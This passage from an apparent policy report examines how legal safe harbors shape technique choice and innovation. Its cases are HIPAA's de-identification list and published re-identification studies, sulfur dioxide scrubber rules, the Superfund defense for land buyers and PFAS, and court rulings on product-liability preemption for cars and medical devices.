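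Sweeney later used newspapers in place of the voter list. For *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, she bought Washington State's hospital data for $50 and collected 81 local news reports about people taken to hospital. She matched 35 of the reports (43%) to one hospital record each. The hospital data included five-digit ZIP codes, so it did not meet the list's requirements either.

### Attacks on data that met the list

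HHS commissioned the health-data test that El Emam and colleagues singled out, and *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* summarizes its design. The testers removed the listed identifiers from 15,000 hospital admission records and compared them with a marketing database of 30,000 records. They found 20 suspected matches. Two were correct, which is 0.013% of the hospital records. An attacker without the hospital's files could not have distinguished those two from the 18 wrong ones.

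In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the newspaper method with hospital data from Maine and Vermont, which gave the quarter of each admission and more geographic detail than HIPAA allows. In Maine, they matched 69 of 244 people named in the news to a single record. After they removed the identifiers on the HIPAA list, the number fell to eight. In Vermont, it fell from 16 of 47 people to five.

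Redacting the files according to the list therefore prevented most of the matches, but 3% of the named people in Maine and 11% in Vermont were still matched. These figures are approximate because Yoo and colleagues did not check the matches with the patients, and their redacted Maine file did not follow the list exactly. It kept codes for seven cities, which the list would remove, and gave no location for anyone else, although the list would allow a three-digit ZIP code.

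The percentages also measure something different from the 0.013% in the government test. Yoo and colleagues looked for the records of people whose accidents had been in the news, while the government's testers started with a hospital's records and tried to name as many patients as they could. A low rate in the government's kind of test is weak evidence that a patient's record is safe from a neighbor or employer who already knows when and why they went to hospital.

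The highest re-identification rate comes from a study of pollution in 50 Californian homes, not from patient data. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, by Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, describes the test. One team held the participants' names, and another tried to recover them from a version of the data with the 18 identifiers removed. The second team bought property tax records for $35 and matched them to details such as the number of rooms and the year the house was built. In one neighborhood, it correctly named eight of 32 participants (25%). When the data gave birth years only in ranges of 10 or 20 years, it named one.

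None of those housing details is on the list. HIPAA did not apply to this study, but researchers often use its list as a benchmark for other kinds of data, including data with many more variables than HHS had in mind.

### Clinical notes and language models

Doctors' notes contain far more than six variables, and language models can now extract them easily. In *Paradox of De-identification* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues at New York University tested this on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients. They removed identifiers with a program called Philter, then trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient from the remaining text: sex, neighborhood, the income level of the area, insurance type, and the year and month of the note. They used the predictions to narrow a database of patients and picked one of the remaining candidates at random.

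At its best setting, this procedure picked the right patient 0.34% of the time. Guessing the most common value of each fact succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the model was right about 37 times as often. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the same rate would expose roughly 170 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records.

Jiang and colleagues gave the attacker some advantages by assuming access to a database of the whole patient population and labeled notes to train on. Even so, more than 99% of the attacker's picks would be wrong, and the attacker would have no way to tell which were right. Some of the predictions also recovered facts that the list does not protect, since it allows a hospital to publish a patient's sex and the year of treatment. But the model dates from 2018 and had only 110 million parameters. An attacker today could use a far more capable model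 and have it search the web for each candidate, which the study did not test.

A more worrying result for the list is that removing the identifiers hardly affected the model's ability to infer which part of New York a patient lived in. On a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, Jiang and colleagues found that the model scored 83 on the original notes, 78 after Philter had removed the identifiers, and 59 with only the diagnosis. The score of only 83 on the original notes suggests that many of them contained no address to remove, which would make the drop look smaller.

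The results of tests on notes also depend on how well the software removes identifiers. A hospital that leaves a name in a note has not met the list's requirements, whatever its software reports. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one trained model found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from an unfamiliar source, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model recovered identifiers missed by both the software and the answer keys that developers use to score it. Some re-identifications from notes may therefore result from software failing to remove listed identifiers rather than from gaps in the list.

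### The case for the list

The list is easy to follow because an organization with an ordinary table of patients can delete or shorten the listed columns without a statistician. The organization also gets legal certainty, and *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) lists lower legal liability and reputational risk among the method's advantages. Many ethics boards waive the need for patients' consent when data is de-identified, which helps researchers. The builders of MIMIC-IV and its predecessor masked the HIPAA identifiers in the records of tens of thousands of intensive-care and emergency patients so that other researchers could use them.

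For simple tables, the remaining risk appears to be low. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, compared with more than half for full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Barth-Jones (2020) uses the same figure to defend the list in *Informing the Public*. Even a unique record doesn't identify anyone until someone links it to a name. Deven McGraw, then a privacy official at HHS, argued in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that critics misunderstand the standard, which was never meant to eliminate all risk.

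El Emam and colleagues likewise concluded that the published attacks do not show that de-identification fails when organizations follow a standard. They have a commercial interest in the question. In *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that all of them consult on de-identification and that El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics.

Following the list can also remove more detail than privacy requires. The average three-digit ZIP area has about 397,000 people, nearly 20 times the threshold, which makes it a poor unit for mapping disease. Krzyzanowski and Manson cite a study in which planning by three-digit areas would have sent too many respirators to health workers in some communities and too few to others. They also cite work showing that a data holder can safely release more precise ages if it makes other fields, such as ethnicity, less specific. The list does not allow this exchange,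 although an expert can approve it.

### Whether the list holds back better methods

Krzyzanowski and Manson call the list the "de facto standard" and report that organizations do not often use expert determination, though they give no counts. They attribute this to the method's vague requirements and the pressure on the expert who has to certify the data.

State hospital databases suggest that the legal reward matters a lot in getting organizations to follow the list. HIPAA does not cover these databases, so states gain no protection under it by following the list. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 33 states sold or shared such data, and only three of them protected it as strictly as HIPAA requires. States may have had other reasons for releasing more detail, but most did not adopt the list on its merits alone.

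Differential privacy is the newer method that critics of the list most often recommend. It adds random noise so that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

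A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease, with ε set at 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, one patient's presence can make any published result at most 10.5% more likely. This limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, which removing identifiers cannot guarantee. The hospital can achieve it by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 patients. That much noise makes little difference to a count of 2,000 but makes a count of 12 unreliable.

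The noise therefore distorts statistics about small groups most. Krzyzanowski and Manson describe a study of death rates in McCulloch County, Texas, where the conventional rate for Black residents was 24% lower than the rate calculated from differentially private data. The two rates for white residents were almost identical. Differential privacy also suits published statistics and synthetic data better than real notes, because a hospital cannot release unaltered notes with this guarantee. Work on text continues, and *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) compares methods.

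Apple and the US Census Bureau have adopted differential privacy. A hospital that used it to publish detailed local figures would have to pay an expert to approve the release, because the list bars most geography smaller than a state. Some compliance offices may not consider it at all. When Krzyzanowski and Manson described differential privacy to one HIPAA compliance officer, the officer replied that "this doesn't play into our office's considerations of deidentification."

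One officer's remark is weak evidence that the list has displaced differential privacy, whose own drawbacks might explain its slow uptake in health research. There is stronger evidence that lock-in favors the list over expert determination, even though expert determination can already produce safer or more useful data in some cases. Jiang and colleagues blame this lock-in on the multibillion-dollar market for de-identified notes, which gives hospitals little reason to pay for methods that might make their data less useful.

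HHS's guidance gives organizations another reason to keep using the list. Under the guidance, knowing about studies that show how to re-identify such data does not by itself give an organization "actual knowledge" that its own data is identifiable. New research can therefore expose a weakness in the list without removing anyone's legal protection. By contrast, some experts put an end date on their approvals because they expect technology to change. Unlike the blanket encryption exemptions, HIPAA also protects the use of any method that an expert approves, so the lock-in is partial and comes from the extra cost and uncertainty of the expert route.

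Sweeney has proposed reducing that uncertainty by treating a dataset as compliant if it leaves no more people identifiable than following the list would. This would give experts a number to aim for, but it would also leave in place any risk that the list fails to control.

A firmer conclusion would need figures on how many data releases use each route and what an expert determination costs. It would also need a test of whether an attacker with a current language model can re-identify patients from clinical notes, after people have checked that every listed identifier is gone and without access to the hospital's own patient database. It is hardest to learn how often anyone re-identifies patients for gain, because people who do so have good reason to keep quiet about it. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks that El Emam and colleagues reviewed.

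## Smokestack scrubbers and contaminated land: two environmental precedents

The encryption exemptions and the HIPAA list offer little evidence of how a legal reward affects research into the techniques it leaves out. American air pollution law offers more, because researchers have tracked decades of patents on ways to limit sulfur dioxide emissions. The sulfur dioxide rule was a mandate that owners of new coal plants had to follow, whereas a firm can turn down a safe harbor and accept ordinary liability. A safe harbor would probably affect research in the same direction, but less strongly.

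### The scrubber rule

Coal contains sulfur, which turns into sulfur dioxide when the coal burns. The gas irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A utility can release less of it by buying coal with less sulfur, washing the coal, or installing a scrubber. Washing involves crushing and wetting the coal so that the heavy, sulfur-bearing pieces settle out. A scrubber treats the exhaust with a substance, such as limestone, that absorbs the sulfur dioxide.

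In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the coal, and let utilities choose how to meet the limit. Some western coal met it without treatment. President Carter signed amendments to the Clean Air Act on August 7, 1977, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). In addition to meeting an emissions limit, new plants now had to remove a percentage of the sulfur dioxide that their coal would otherwise have released. In 1979 EPA set the percentage at between 70% and 90%, depending on the coal.

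The table applies both rules to two invented coals, with amounts in pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu.

| | High-sulfur coal | Low-sulfur coal |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions if untreated | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Removal required in 1971 | 80% | None |
| Emissions under the 1971 rule | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Removal required in 1979 | 90% | 70% |
| Emissions under the 1979 rule | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The 1979 rule did not name scrubbers, but in practice a new plant needed one whatever coal it burned, because washing coal removes at most 40% of the sulfur.

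*Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, gives a political explanation for the scrubber requirement. Mines in the eastern United States produced much of the country's high-sulfur coal. Under the 1971 limit, many midwestern firms found it cheaper to haul low-sulfur coal from the West than to burn nearby coal and install a scrubber. If every new plant needed a scrubber anyway, western coal lost much of its advantage. Eastern producers therefore stopped fighting pollution standards and backed "the costliest possible clean-air solution" (from the book, quoted in Truth on the Market's *Dirty Coal’s Rent-Seeking Pays Off*, 2006). Environmental groups also supported scrubbers.

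Ackerman and Hassler thought this alliance would cost the public tens of billions of dollars for goals that other methods could reach more cheaply. Brady's (1982) review, also titled *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, summarizes their argument that Congress should have set air quality targets and left EPA to find the means. In their view, Congress instead made engineering judgments beyond its competence, and nobody seriously considered washing the coal.

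*Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, a reply by Lowell Smith of EPA and Russell Randle, a former colleague there, argues that the book attacked the wrong rule. EPA proposed 90% removal for all coal in 1978, but the rule it adopted let plants with low-sulfur coal remove less. Those plants could use dry scrubbers, which were cheaper than the usual wet ones. The comment cites forecasts that the adopted rule would make national emissions in 1995 about 14% lower than under the 1971 rule. It would require $48 billion in capital between 1983 and 2000, compared with $40 billion under the 1971 rule and $82 billion under the 1978 proposal.

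A strict rule for new plants can raise emissions, because expensive requirements give utilities a reason to keep older, dirtier plants running. In the forecasts for the Midwest, emissions were 171,000 tons higher under the 1978 proposal than under the 1971 rule. Under the adopted rule, they were 186,000 tons lower, but only if dry scrubbers cost as little as EPA expected.

A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1981, but Smith and Randle's own figures give Ackerman and Hassler some support. EPA had modeled a simpler rule that lowered the emissions limit and left the method open. In the model, this rule cost almost the same as the adopted one, and the difference in emissions was within the margin of error. If the model was right, requiring a percentage reduction achieved nothing measurable beyond what a lower emissions limit would have.

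### Which techniques inventors worked on

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, collected 2,681 American patents relevant to controlling sulfur dioxide. Inventors filed no more than four a year before 1970, when Congress first provided for national standards, and at least 76 a year afterwards. In a more carefully selected set of 1,237 patents, filings peaked in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992, close to the dates of new or expected laws.

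Laws, rules and one failed bill explain 64% of the variation over time in the smaller set and 39% in the larger one. Government research spending explains only 4% in the larger set. The figures for regulation may be somewhat too high, because Taylor and colleagues had to judge when inventors were responding to each event. But the jump after 1970 is too large to depend on that judgment.

The 1979 rule also changed what inventors worked on. Patents on cleaning coal before it is burned had grown rapidly in the early 1970s, when a new plant could still comply by burning cleaned coal. After 1979 these patents fell steeply, while research on dry scrubbers advanced. In 1990 Congress passed a law that utilities could partly meet by burning cleaned coal, but patenting in that field did not recover.

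Inventors may have been right to give up on washing, since it removes far less sulfur than a scrubber. But the 1979 rule applied only to new and substantially modified plants, and washing might have reduced emissions at old ones, where Ackerman and Hassler wanted to use it. Smith and Randle disputed that washing at old plants would have been cheaper and faster than scrubbing at new ones.

Scrubbers improved a great deal. Early ones corroded and clogged, and operators sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Using data from 88 American plants, Taylor and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers reduced their running costs by 17%. Over about twenty years, the capital cost of a scrubber that removed 90% of a standard plant's sulfur dioxide fell by half.

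### What changed when utilities could trade permits

A fixed removal requirement gives a utility no reason to pay for a scrubber that removes more than the rule requires. Suppose a plant would emit 20,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year without a scrubber and must remove 90%. Removing 95% would keep another 1,000 tons out of the air each year but gain the utility nothing, while a cheaper way to remove 90% would save it money every year.

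The 1990 law changed this calculation by capping total emissions and giving utilities permits they could trade. If a permit to emit one ton sells for $150, the better scrubber in the example earns the utility $150,000 a year.

In *Pollution control innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2003) tested whether innovation responded to this difference. He combined scrubber patents with data on individual power plants to see whether new inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run or better at removing sulfur dioxide, before and after 1990. Innovation under the mandate lowered costs without raising the share of sulfur dioxide removed, while innovation after 1990 also raised that share.

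Taylor and colleagues attribute less of the improvement to trading. They found that the best wet scrubbers already removed 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989, and that most of the improvement in cost and performance came before the 1990 law. This can be consistent with Popp's findings, because a manufacturer may sell a scrubber that removes 95% while a utility that needs only 90% has no reason to pay for it. Popp also compares two periods that differed in more than their pollution laws.

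Trading also discouraged some techniques. Utilities mostly complied by burning low-sulfur coal at many plants and installing highly effective wet scrubbers at a few. This ended expectations of a boom in dry scrubbers, and manufacturers and the utilities' research institute cut back their scrubber research. Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, nevertheless judge the program a great success by almost all measures. A policy can therefore reduce pollution cheaply with existing techniques while doing little to develop new ones.

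The years when scrubbers were mandated are the closer parallel to a safe harbor. If a safe harbor requires a fixed level of performance, firms have a reason to look for cheaper ways to reach that level, and liability relief weakens their reason to exceed it.

### The defense for buyers of contaminated land

Buyers of contaminated land can use a true safe harbor. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, or the Superfund law) makes the current owner of a contaminated site strictly liable for cleaning it up (Hanson Bridgett, *EPA Designates Two PFAS Compounds Hazardous Substances*, 2024). A company can buy a disused factory and owe millions of dollars to clean up chemicals that someone else spilled decades earlier.

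In 1986, Congress gave some protection to buyers who had no reason to know of the contamination. In 2002, it extended protection to buyers who knew about it and to owners whose land was contaminated by a neighboring site. All of them must have made "all appropriate inquiries" into the property's past before buying it. The protection is an affirmative defense, so owners have to prove that they met its conditions. Some conditions continue after the purchase, and an owner who fails to maintain a barrier over polluted soil may lose the defense.

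EPA's regulation, 40 CFR Part 312, specifies the inquiries. An environmental professional inspects the site, interviews people who know it, and searches government records and historical sources such as old maps. The professional does not have to take soil or water samples.

The regulation also accepts a private standard, ASTM International's E1527. Consultants call an assessment under this standard a "Phase I". Buyers may follow the regulation's own text instead, but EPA's *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2022) describes the two as having no legally significant differences. The choice therefore does little for a buyer who prefers another technique. For example, a buyer who tested the soil thoroughly but skipped the interviews would not qualify under either.

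Phase I assessments have become routine. LexBlog's *EPA Finally Finalizes Phase I Environmental Site Assessment Rule* (2022) describes them as part of the vast majority of property deals, and Peacock, an environmental consultant, calls them the "gold standard" in slides for a 2025 conference. Both descriptions are practitioners' impressions rather than counts. The safe harbor is not the only cause, because lenders also use the assessments to judge whether a property is good security for a loan. But ASTM wrote the standard, first published in 1993, to help buyers qualify for the Superfund defense, so the law clearly influenced its form.

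More assessments do not necessarily mean cleaner land. The defense rewards a buyer for finding out about contamination. The buyer must then take reasonable steps to contain it, but someone else may remain responsible for the full cleanup. EPA's separate audit policy covers a different situation. It reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, while the buyer of polluted land may have broken no rule.

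### Replacing old versions of the standard

E1527 has a timetable for revision, unlike HIPAA's list of identifiers. According to Peacock, ASTM reviews it every five years and must approve a new version within eight years. EPA then decides whether to accept that version for the purchaser defense.

| Version | EPA began accepting it | EPA stopped accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| E1527-05 | November 2005 | October 2015 |
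| E1527-13 | December 2013 | February 2024 |
| E1527-21 | February 2023 | Current version |

Revising a standard does little to prevent lock-in if the old version still qualifies buyers for the same protection. EPA nearly allowed this in March 2022, when it proposed to accept the 2021 version of ASTM's standard while still accepting the 2013 one. Several of the thirteen commenters objected that ASTM was retiring the older version and that it no longer represented customary practice. They also warned that buyers would receive competing bids from consultants using different standards. EPA changed its plan and gave buyers a year to switch. It later set the same limit when it replaced the standard for forests and rural land.

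The process is slow. The 2013 and 2021 versions each came eight years after the one before, and the 2013 version continued to protect buyers legally for more than two years after ASTM published its replacement. Both retired versions protected buyers for about a decade.

EPA can refuse to accept a version of the standard, but ASTM, a private organization, decides what each version contains. When two commenters asked for changes to the 2021 standard, such as different requirements for searching property records, EPA told them to take their requests to ASTM.

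### The chemicals that assessments could ignore

The regulatory treatment of PFAS shows a problem that the timetable could not fix. PFAS are synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly, and manufacturers have used them in firefighting foam, nonstick coatings and water-resistant fabrics. KERAMIDA's *How Does The New EPA PFAS Rule Affect Due Diligence* puts their number at about 15,000, including PFOA and PFOS, two of the most widely used.

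EPA was concerned about these chemicals long before Phase I assessments had to cover them. In 2016 it issued a drinking water health advisory of 70 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS, alone or combined. In 2020 it added 172 PFAS to its national inventory of toxic releases. But neither step made the chemicals "hazardous substances" under the Superfund law, which defines that term largely by reference to lists in other statutes.

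E1527 requires a consultant to look for signs of hazardous substances and petroleum products. Taft's *Emerging Contaminants and Phase I ESAs*, written while ASTM was preparing the 2021 version, explains that PFAS did not then count as either, so a consultant did not have to consider them in a standard assessment. A report on a former fire-training ground could meet the standard without mentioning firefighting foam that contained PFAS.

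ASTM addressed the problem in its 2021 revision but left PFAS optional. Downey Brand's *New Phase I Environmental Site Assessment Standard Makes Strides* (2022) notes that the new version mentions emerging contaminants that Superfund does not yet regulate. It lists them with asbestos, radon and mold as matters outside the required scope, which a client can pay to add. Even this mention worried one commenter, who told EPA it could expose landowners to liability prematurely.

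The requirement changed only when EPA designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances. EPA published the rule on May 8, 2024, and it took effect on July 8, according to TRC Companies' *PFOA and PFOS Are Now CERCLA Hazardous Substances*. ASTM did not have to revise its 2021 standard, because an appendix quoted by AEI Consultants brings an emerging contaminant into the required scope once it becomes a hazardous substance under federal law. This avoids the problem with the federal encryption guidance, which kept naming a testing standard after NIST had replaced it.

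EPA decided in September 2025 to keep the designation (BCLP, *EPA Retains PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*, 2025). According to Holland & Knight (2025), EPA has since confirmed that buyers must look for signs of both PFOA and PFOS to qualify for protection.

ASTM's scheduled revision appeared five years after the health advisory and still left PFAS out. The change eventually came from EPA's list, about eight years after the advisory. Revising the standard can improve how consultants search, but the federal list determines which substances they must search for.

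This arrangement made sense before 2024, when PFAS alone did not make a landowner liable under Superfund and buyers needed no federal defense against them. A broader assessment would have cost more without adding protection under that law. But once EPA lists a substance, Superfund liability can extend to old spills. A buyer who obtained a standard assessment in 2020 may now own land with a listed contaminant that nobody looked for. That buyer can argue that it made all the inquiries the law then required, but this does not help anyone who has been drinking contaminated water.

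Taft reports that even before EPA acted, many informed lenders gave consultants their own lists of things to check beyond the standard, because they relied on the assessments when deciding whether to lend. These lenders treated the recognized technique as a minimum, while a buyer who wanted only the legal defense had less reason to ask for more.

The same gap remains for the other PFAS compounds, which consultants may still treat as optional. If ASTM keeps to its eight-year limit, the next version of E1527 is due by 2029.

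## Product law: when meeting a government standard blocks a lawsuit

Meeting a safety standard usually doesn't protect the maker of a car or a medical device from liability the way commissioning a standard assessment can protect a buyer of contaminated land. In most American states, an injured person can still argue that a reasonable manufacturer would have done more than the law or the industry's customs required.

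### Compliance as evidence

The classic decision is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats were towing coal barges in 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had forecast bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

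American courts treat government standards in much the same way. Under Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of state law by the American Law Institute, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. If the product complies, the jury should take that into account but may still find it defective.

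This default gives a firm some credit for using the technique in a standard without making the technique a safe harbor. The invented firm described earlier chose between technique A and the safer technique B, and switched to A once the law removed more than 40% of its liability. If evidence of compliance with a standard that names A defeats one claim in five, the firm's liability falls by only 20%, and it stays with B. But the firm can't know in advance how much a jury will care about compliance.

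Some states depart from the default. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer facing a strict liability claim cannot show the jury that its product met industry and government standards. Justice Mundy (2023) announced the state supreme court's decision to keep that ban. Texas instead presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard, though the plaintiff can rebut this by proving that the standard was inadequate. From 1996 until a repeal took effect in 2024, Michigan barred most lawsuits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

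### The missing airbag

Federal law can also block a state lawsuit through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that preemption can block some lawsuits over cars, even though the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 seems to rule this out. Under the Act's "saving clause," compliance with a federal safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law that includes most tort claims.

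Alexis Geier was seriously injured in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she and her parents sued Honda for leaving it out. When Honda built the car, the federal standard required each manufacturer to install "passive restraints" in only some of its cars. These restraints, mainly airbags and automatic seat belts, protect people without their having to do anything.

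Justice Breyer's opinion explains why the Department of Transportation had not simply required airbags. In the early 1970s, the department let manufacturers install a device that kept a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress prohibited the department from requiring it. The department feared a similar backlash against airbags, which would add about $320 to the price of a car and cost about $800 to replace. Airbags could also injure people sitting out of position, especially children. By April 2000, regulators had confirmed 158 deaths caused by airbags.

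The department's 1984 rule therefore set a performance requirement and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. The requirement applied to 10% of each manufacturer's cars from September 1986, rising to all new cars three years later. To encourage airbags, the rule counted each car with an airbag as 1.5 cars, so a manufacturer could meet a 30,000-car requirement with 20,000 airbag cars.

The majority concluded that Geier's claim conflicted with this plan. If state law had required an airbag in her Accord, it would have required one in every similar car, and manufacturers would have lost the choice the department wanted them to have. The four dissenters read the rule as a minimum and thought that more airbags sooner could only be better.

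In *Geier v. American Honda*, preemption kept several techniques in use by blocking a lawsuit that would have favored one. The safe harbors for encryption and for removing 18 identifiers, by contrast, favor one technique over others. The U.S. Department of Justice also argued in its brief that widespread use of both airbags and automatic belts was "the only way to develop definitive data" on which worked better. That is a further reason to preserve variety, because such data would address one cause of lock-in, the shortage of evidence about techniques that few firms use.

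Protecting every option was not enough to create variety. A few years before the 1984 rule, the department had learned that manufacturers planned to meet an earlier version by using automatic belts, which were cheaper, in more than 99% of the cars they equipped. The 1984 rule therefore gave extra credit for airbags. A safe harbor that protects several AI safety techniques equally may likewise lead many developers to choose the cheapest one.

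The variety was also temporary, because in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new passenger cars by the 1998 model year. The department had used the mix of devices to learn and to win over the public, and some of the resulting harm fell on people injured in cars without airbags.

### The lap belt

Many courts then read *Geier* to mean that a manufacturer could not be sued for choosing an option that a federal rule allowed. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 collision while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal rule allowed either type of belt in her seat.

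All eight participating justices let the family's lawsuit proceed. Seven of them distinguished the case from *Geier* by looking at why the department had left manufacturers a choice.

| The department's view of | Passive restraints, 1984 | Belts for rear inner seats, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Public acceptance | Feared a backlash against airbags | Expected people to accept shoulder belts |
| Added danger | Airbags could injure children and others out of position | Saw no significant added danger from shoulder belts |
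| A mix of devices | Wanted one, to compare devices and develop better ones | Had no interest in one |
| Cost | Worried that owners would not replace used airbags | Thought shoulder belts not yet worth the cost, which was falling |

The majority held that when an agency declines to require a precaution because it costs too much, manufacturers can still be liable for omitting it. Agencies weigh costs in most safety rules, so the opposite reading would turn nearly every minimum standard into a maximum. Justice Sotomayor added that a rule giving manufacturers a choice blocks a lawsuit only when the agency needs them to have that choice to achieve its goal.

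Justice Thomas agreed with the result but thought the saving clause settled the matter, and he objected that the majority had decided the case by psychoanalyzing regulators. His criticism matters to anyone who wants a safe harbor to provide certainty. Two options in the same federal rule looked similar, but only one protected manufacturers from lawsuits. Mazda did not learn which kind it had chosen until 18 years after the minivan's model year. A legislature could avoid this by stating in the rule whether a permitted choice also protects the firm from lawsuits.

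Federal rules had already changed in 2007 to require lap-and-shoulder belts in all seats, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Court says Mazda can be sued over seat-belt death*. Before that change, a manufacturer that kept installing lap belts could comply with the federal rule and still face a jury trial.

### Medical devices with full FDA approval

Congress gave medical device makers stronger protection. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and they contain no general saving clause like the one for cars. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this bar covers lawsuits over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review.

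Charles Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery after a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while his doctor was using it to widen a blocked artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on its label, which also warned against using it in patients with Riegel's condition. The FDA had approved the catheter's design and label, so Riegel could not argue that either should have been different. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2012) lists the claims that approval can block, including strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labeling. Patients can still bring "parallel" claims that a company broke the FDA's rules, for example by building a device that differed from the approved design.

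This protection depends on a review of the particular device. For premarket approval, the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weighs the device's benefits against its risks. Most devices go through an easier process, called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. The Court held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance does not block ordinary design claims, because that review tests for equivalence rather than safety.

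Justice Scalia argued for the majority that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, so a verdict could push a manufacturer toward a catheter that is safer but works less well. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the law after a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, injured many women. She doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' right to sue without providing any other compensation. A 2009 bill in Congress to restore that right did not pass.

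### Improving an approved device

*Riegel* protects the version of a device that the FDA approved. To make a change that affects safety or effectiveness, a manufacturer must first apply for supplemental approval, which the FDA judges by largely the same criteria as the original application. A manufacturer that makes the change without permission breaks federal law and may face a parallel claim. The new version gains protection once the FDA approves it.

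An older version of a device also keeps its protection after the FDA approves a corrected one. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) describes a lawsuit over a Medtronic device that could short-circuit. The FDA had already approved a version that fixed the problem, and the plaintiff argued that Medtronic should have stopped selling the original. The court disagreed, because a supplemental approval does not end the right to sell the earlier design. The manufacturer keeps that right until the FDA withdraws it after notice and a hearing. The EPA, by contrast, gave buyers of contaminated land one year to stop using the old assessment standard.

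Suppose an approved implant causes 20 serious injuries a year, each worth $1 million in damages, and the manufacturer could reduce that to five with a redesign costing $8 million, including FDA review. Under ordinary liability, the redesign would save the manufacturer $15 million in damages in the first year. If the manufacturer were fully protected from liability, the redesign would save it nothing in damages, so it would need another reason to pay for the change.

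Manufacturers do have other reasons to make a device safer. Surgeons may prefer a safer implant, and the FDA can withdraw approval if injury reports show that a device is unsafe. Ordinary liability can also delay a redesign, because a plaintiff may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Courts differ on when they allow this, but lawyers advise manufacturers to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit.

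*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found evidence that lawsuits delay new products. The study followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced a major group of lawsuits over a type of device, its yearly chance of applying to sell a new product of that type fell by about 40%, from 37% to roughly 22%. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications returned to their earlier rate from around the second year after the lawsuits ended. Patenting did not slow, which suggests that companies kept inventing but held back the products.

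Lawsuits over fully approved devices fell after *Riegel*, and Galasso and Luo used this change to check their main result. They also found that devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by the share of problem reports that involved death or injury. *Riegel* therefore probably spared manufacturers some long interruptions in launching new devices and weakened one source of pressure to make those devices safer. The study does not establish which effect matters more to patients.

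That pressure also depends on what the public can find out, because a safe harbor does little for a manufacturer whose products cause harms that stay hidden. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device report many problems in summaries that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo found that published reports made lawsuits more likely, while the 5.8 million unpublished ones had no such effect.

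Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its review of some established device types. Moving a device out of the class that needs premarket approval also removes the protection that *Riegel* gives. Innovation and market entry increased, and procedure prices fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and in settings with higher liability. In earlier slides, Rogers put one such decline at 25% and attributed it to the risk of lawsuits.

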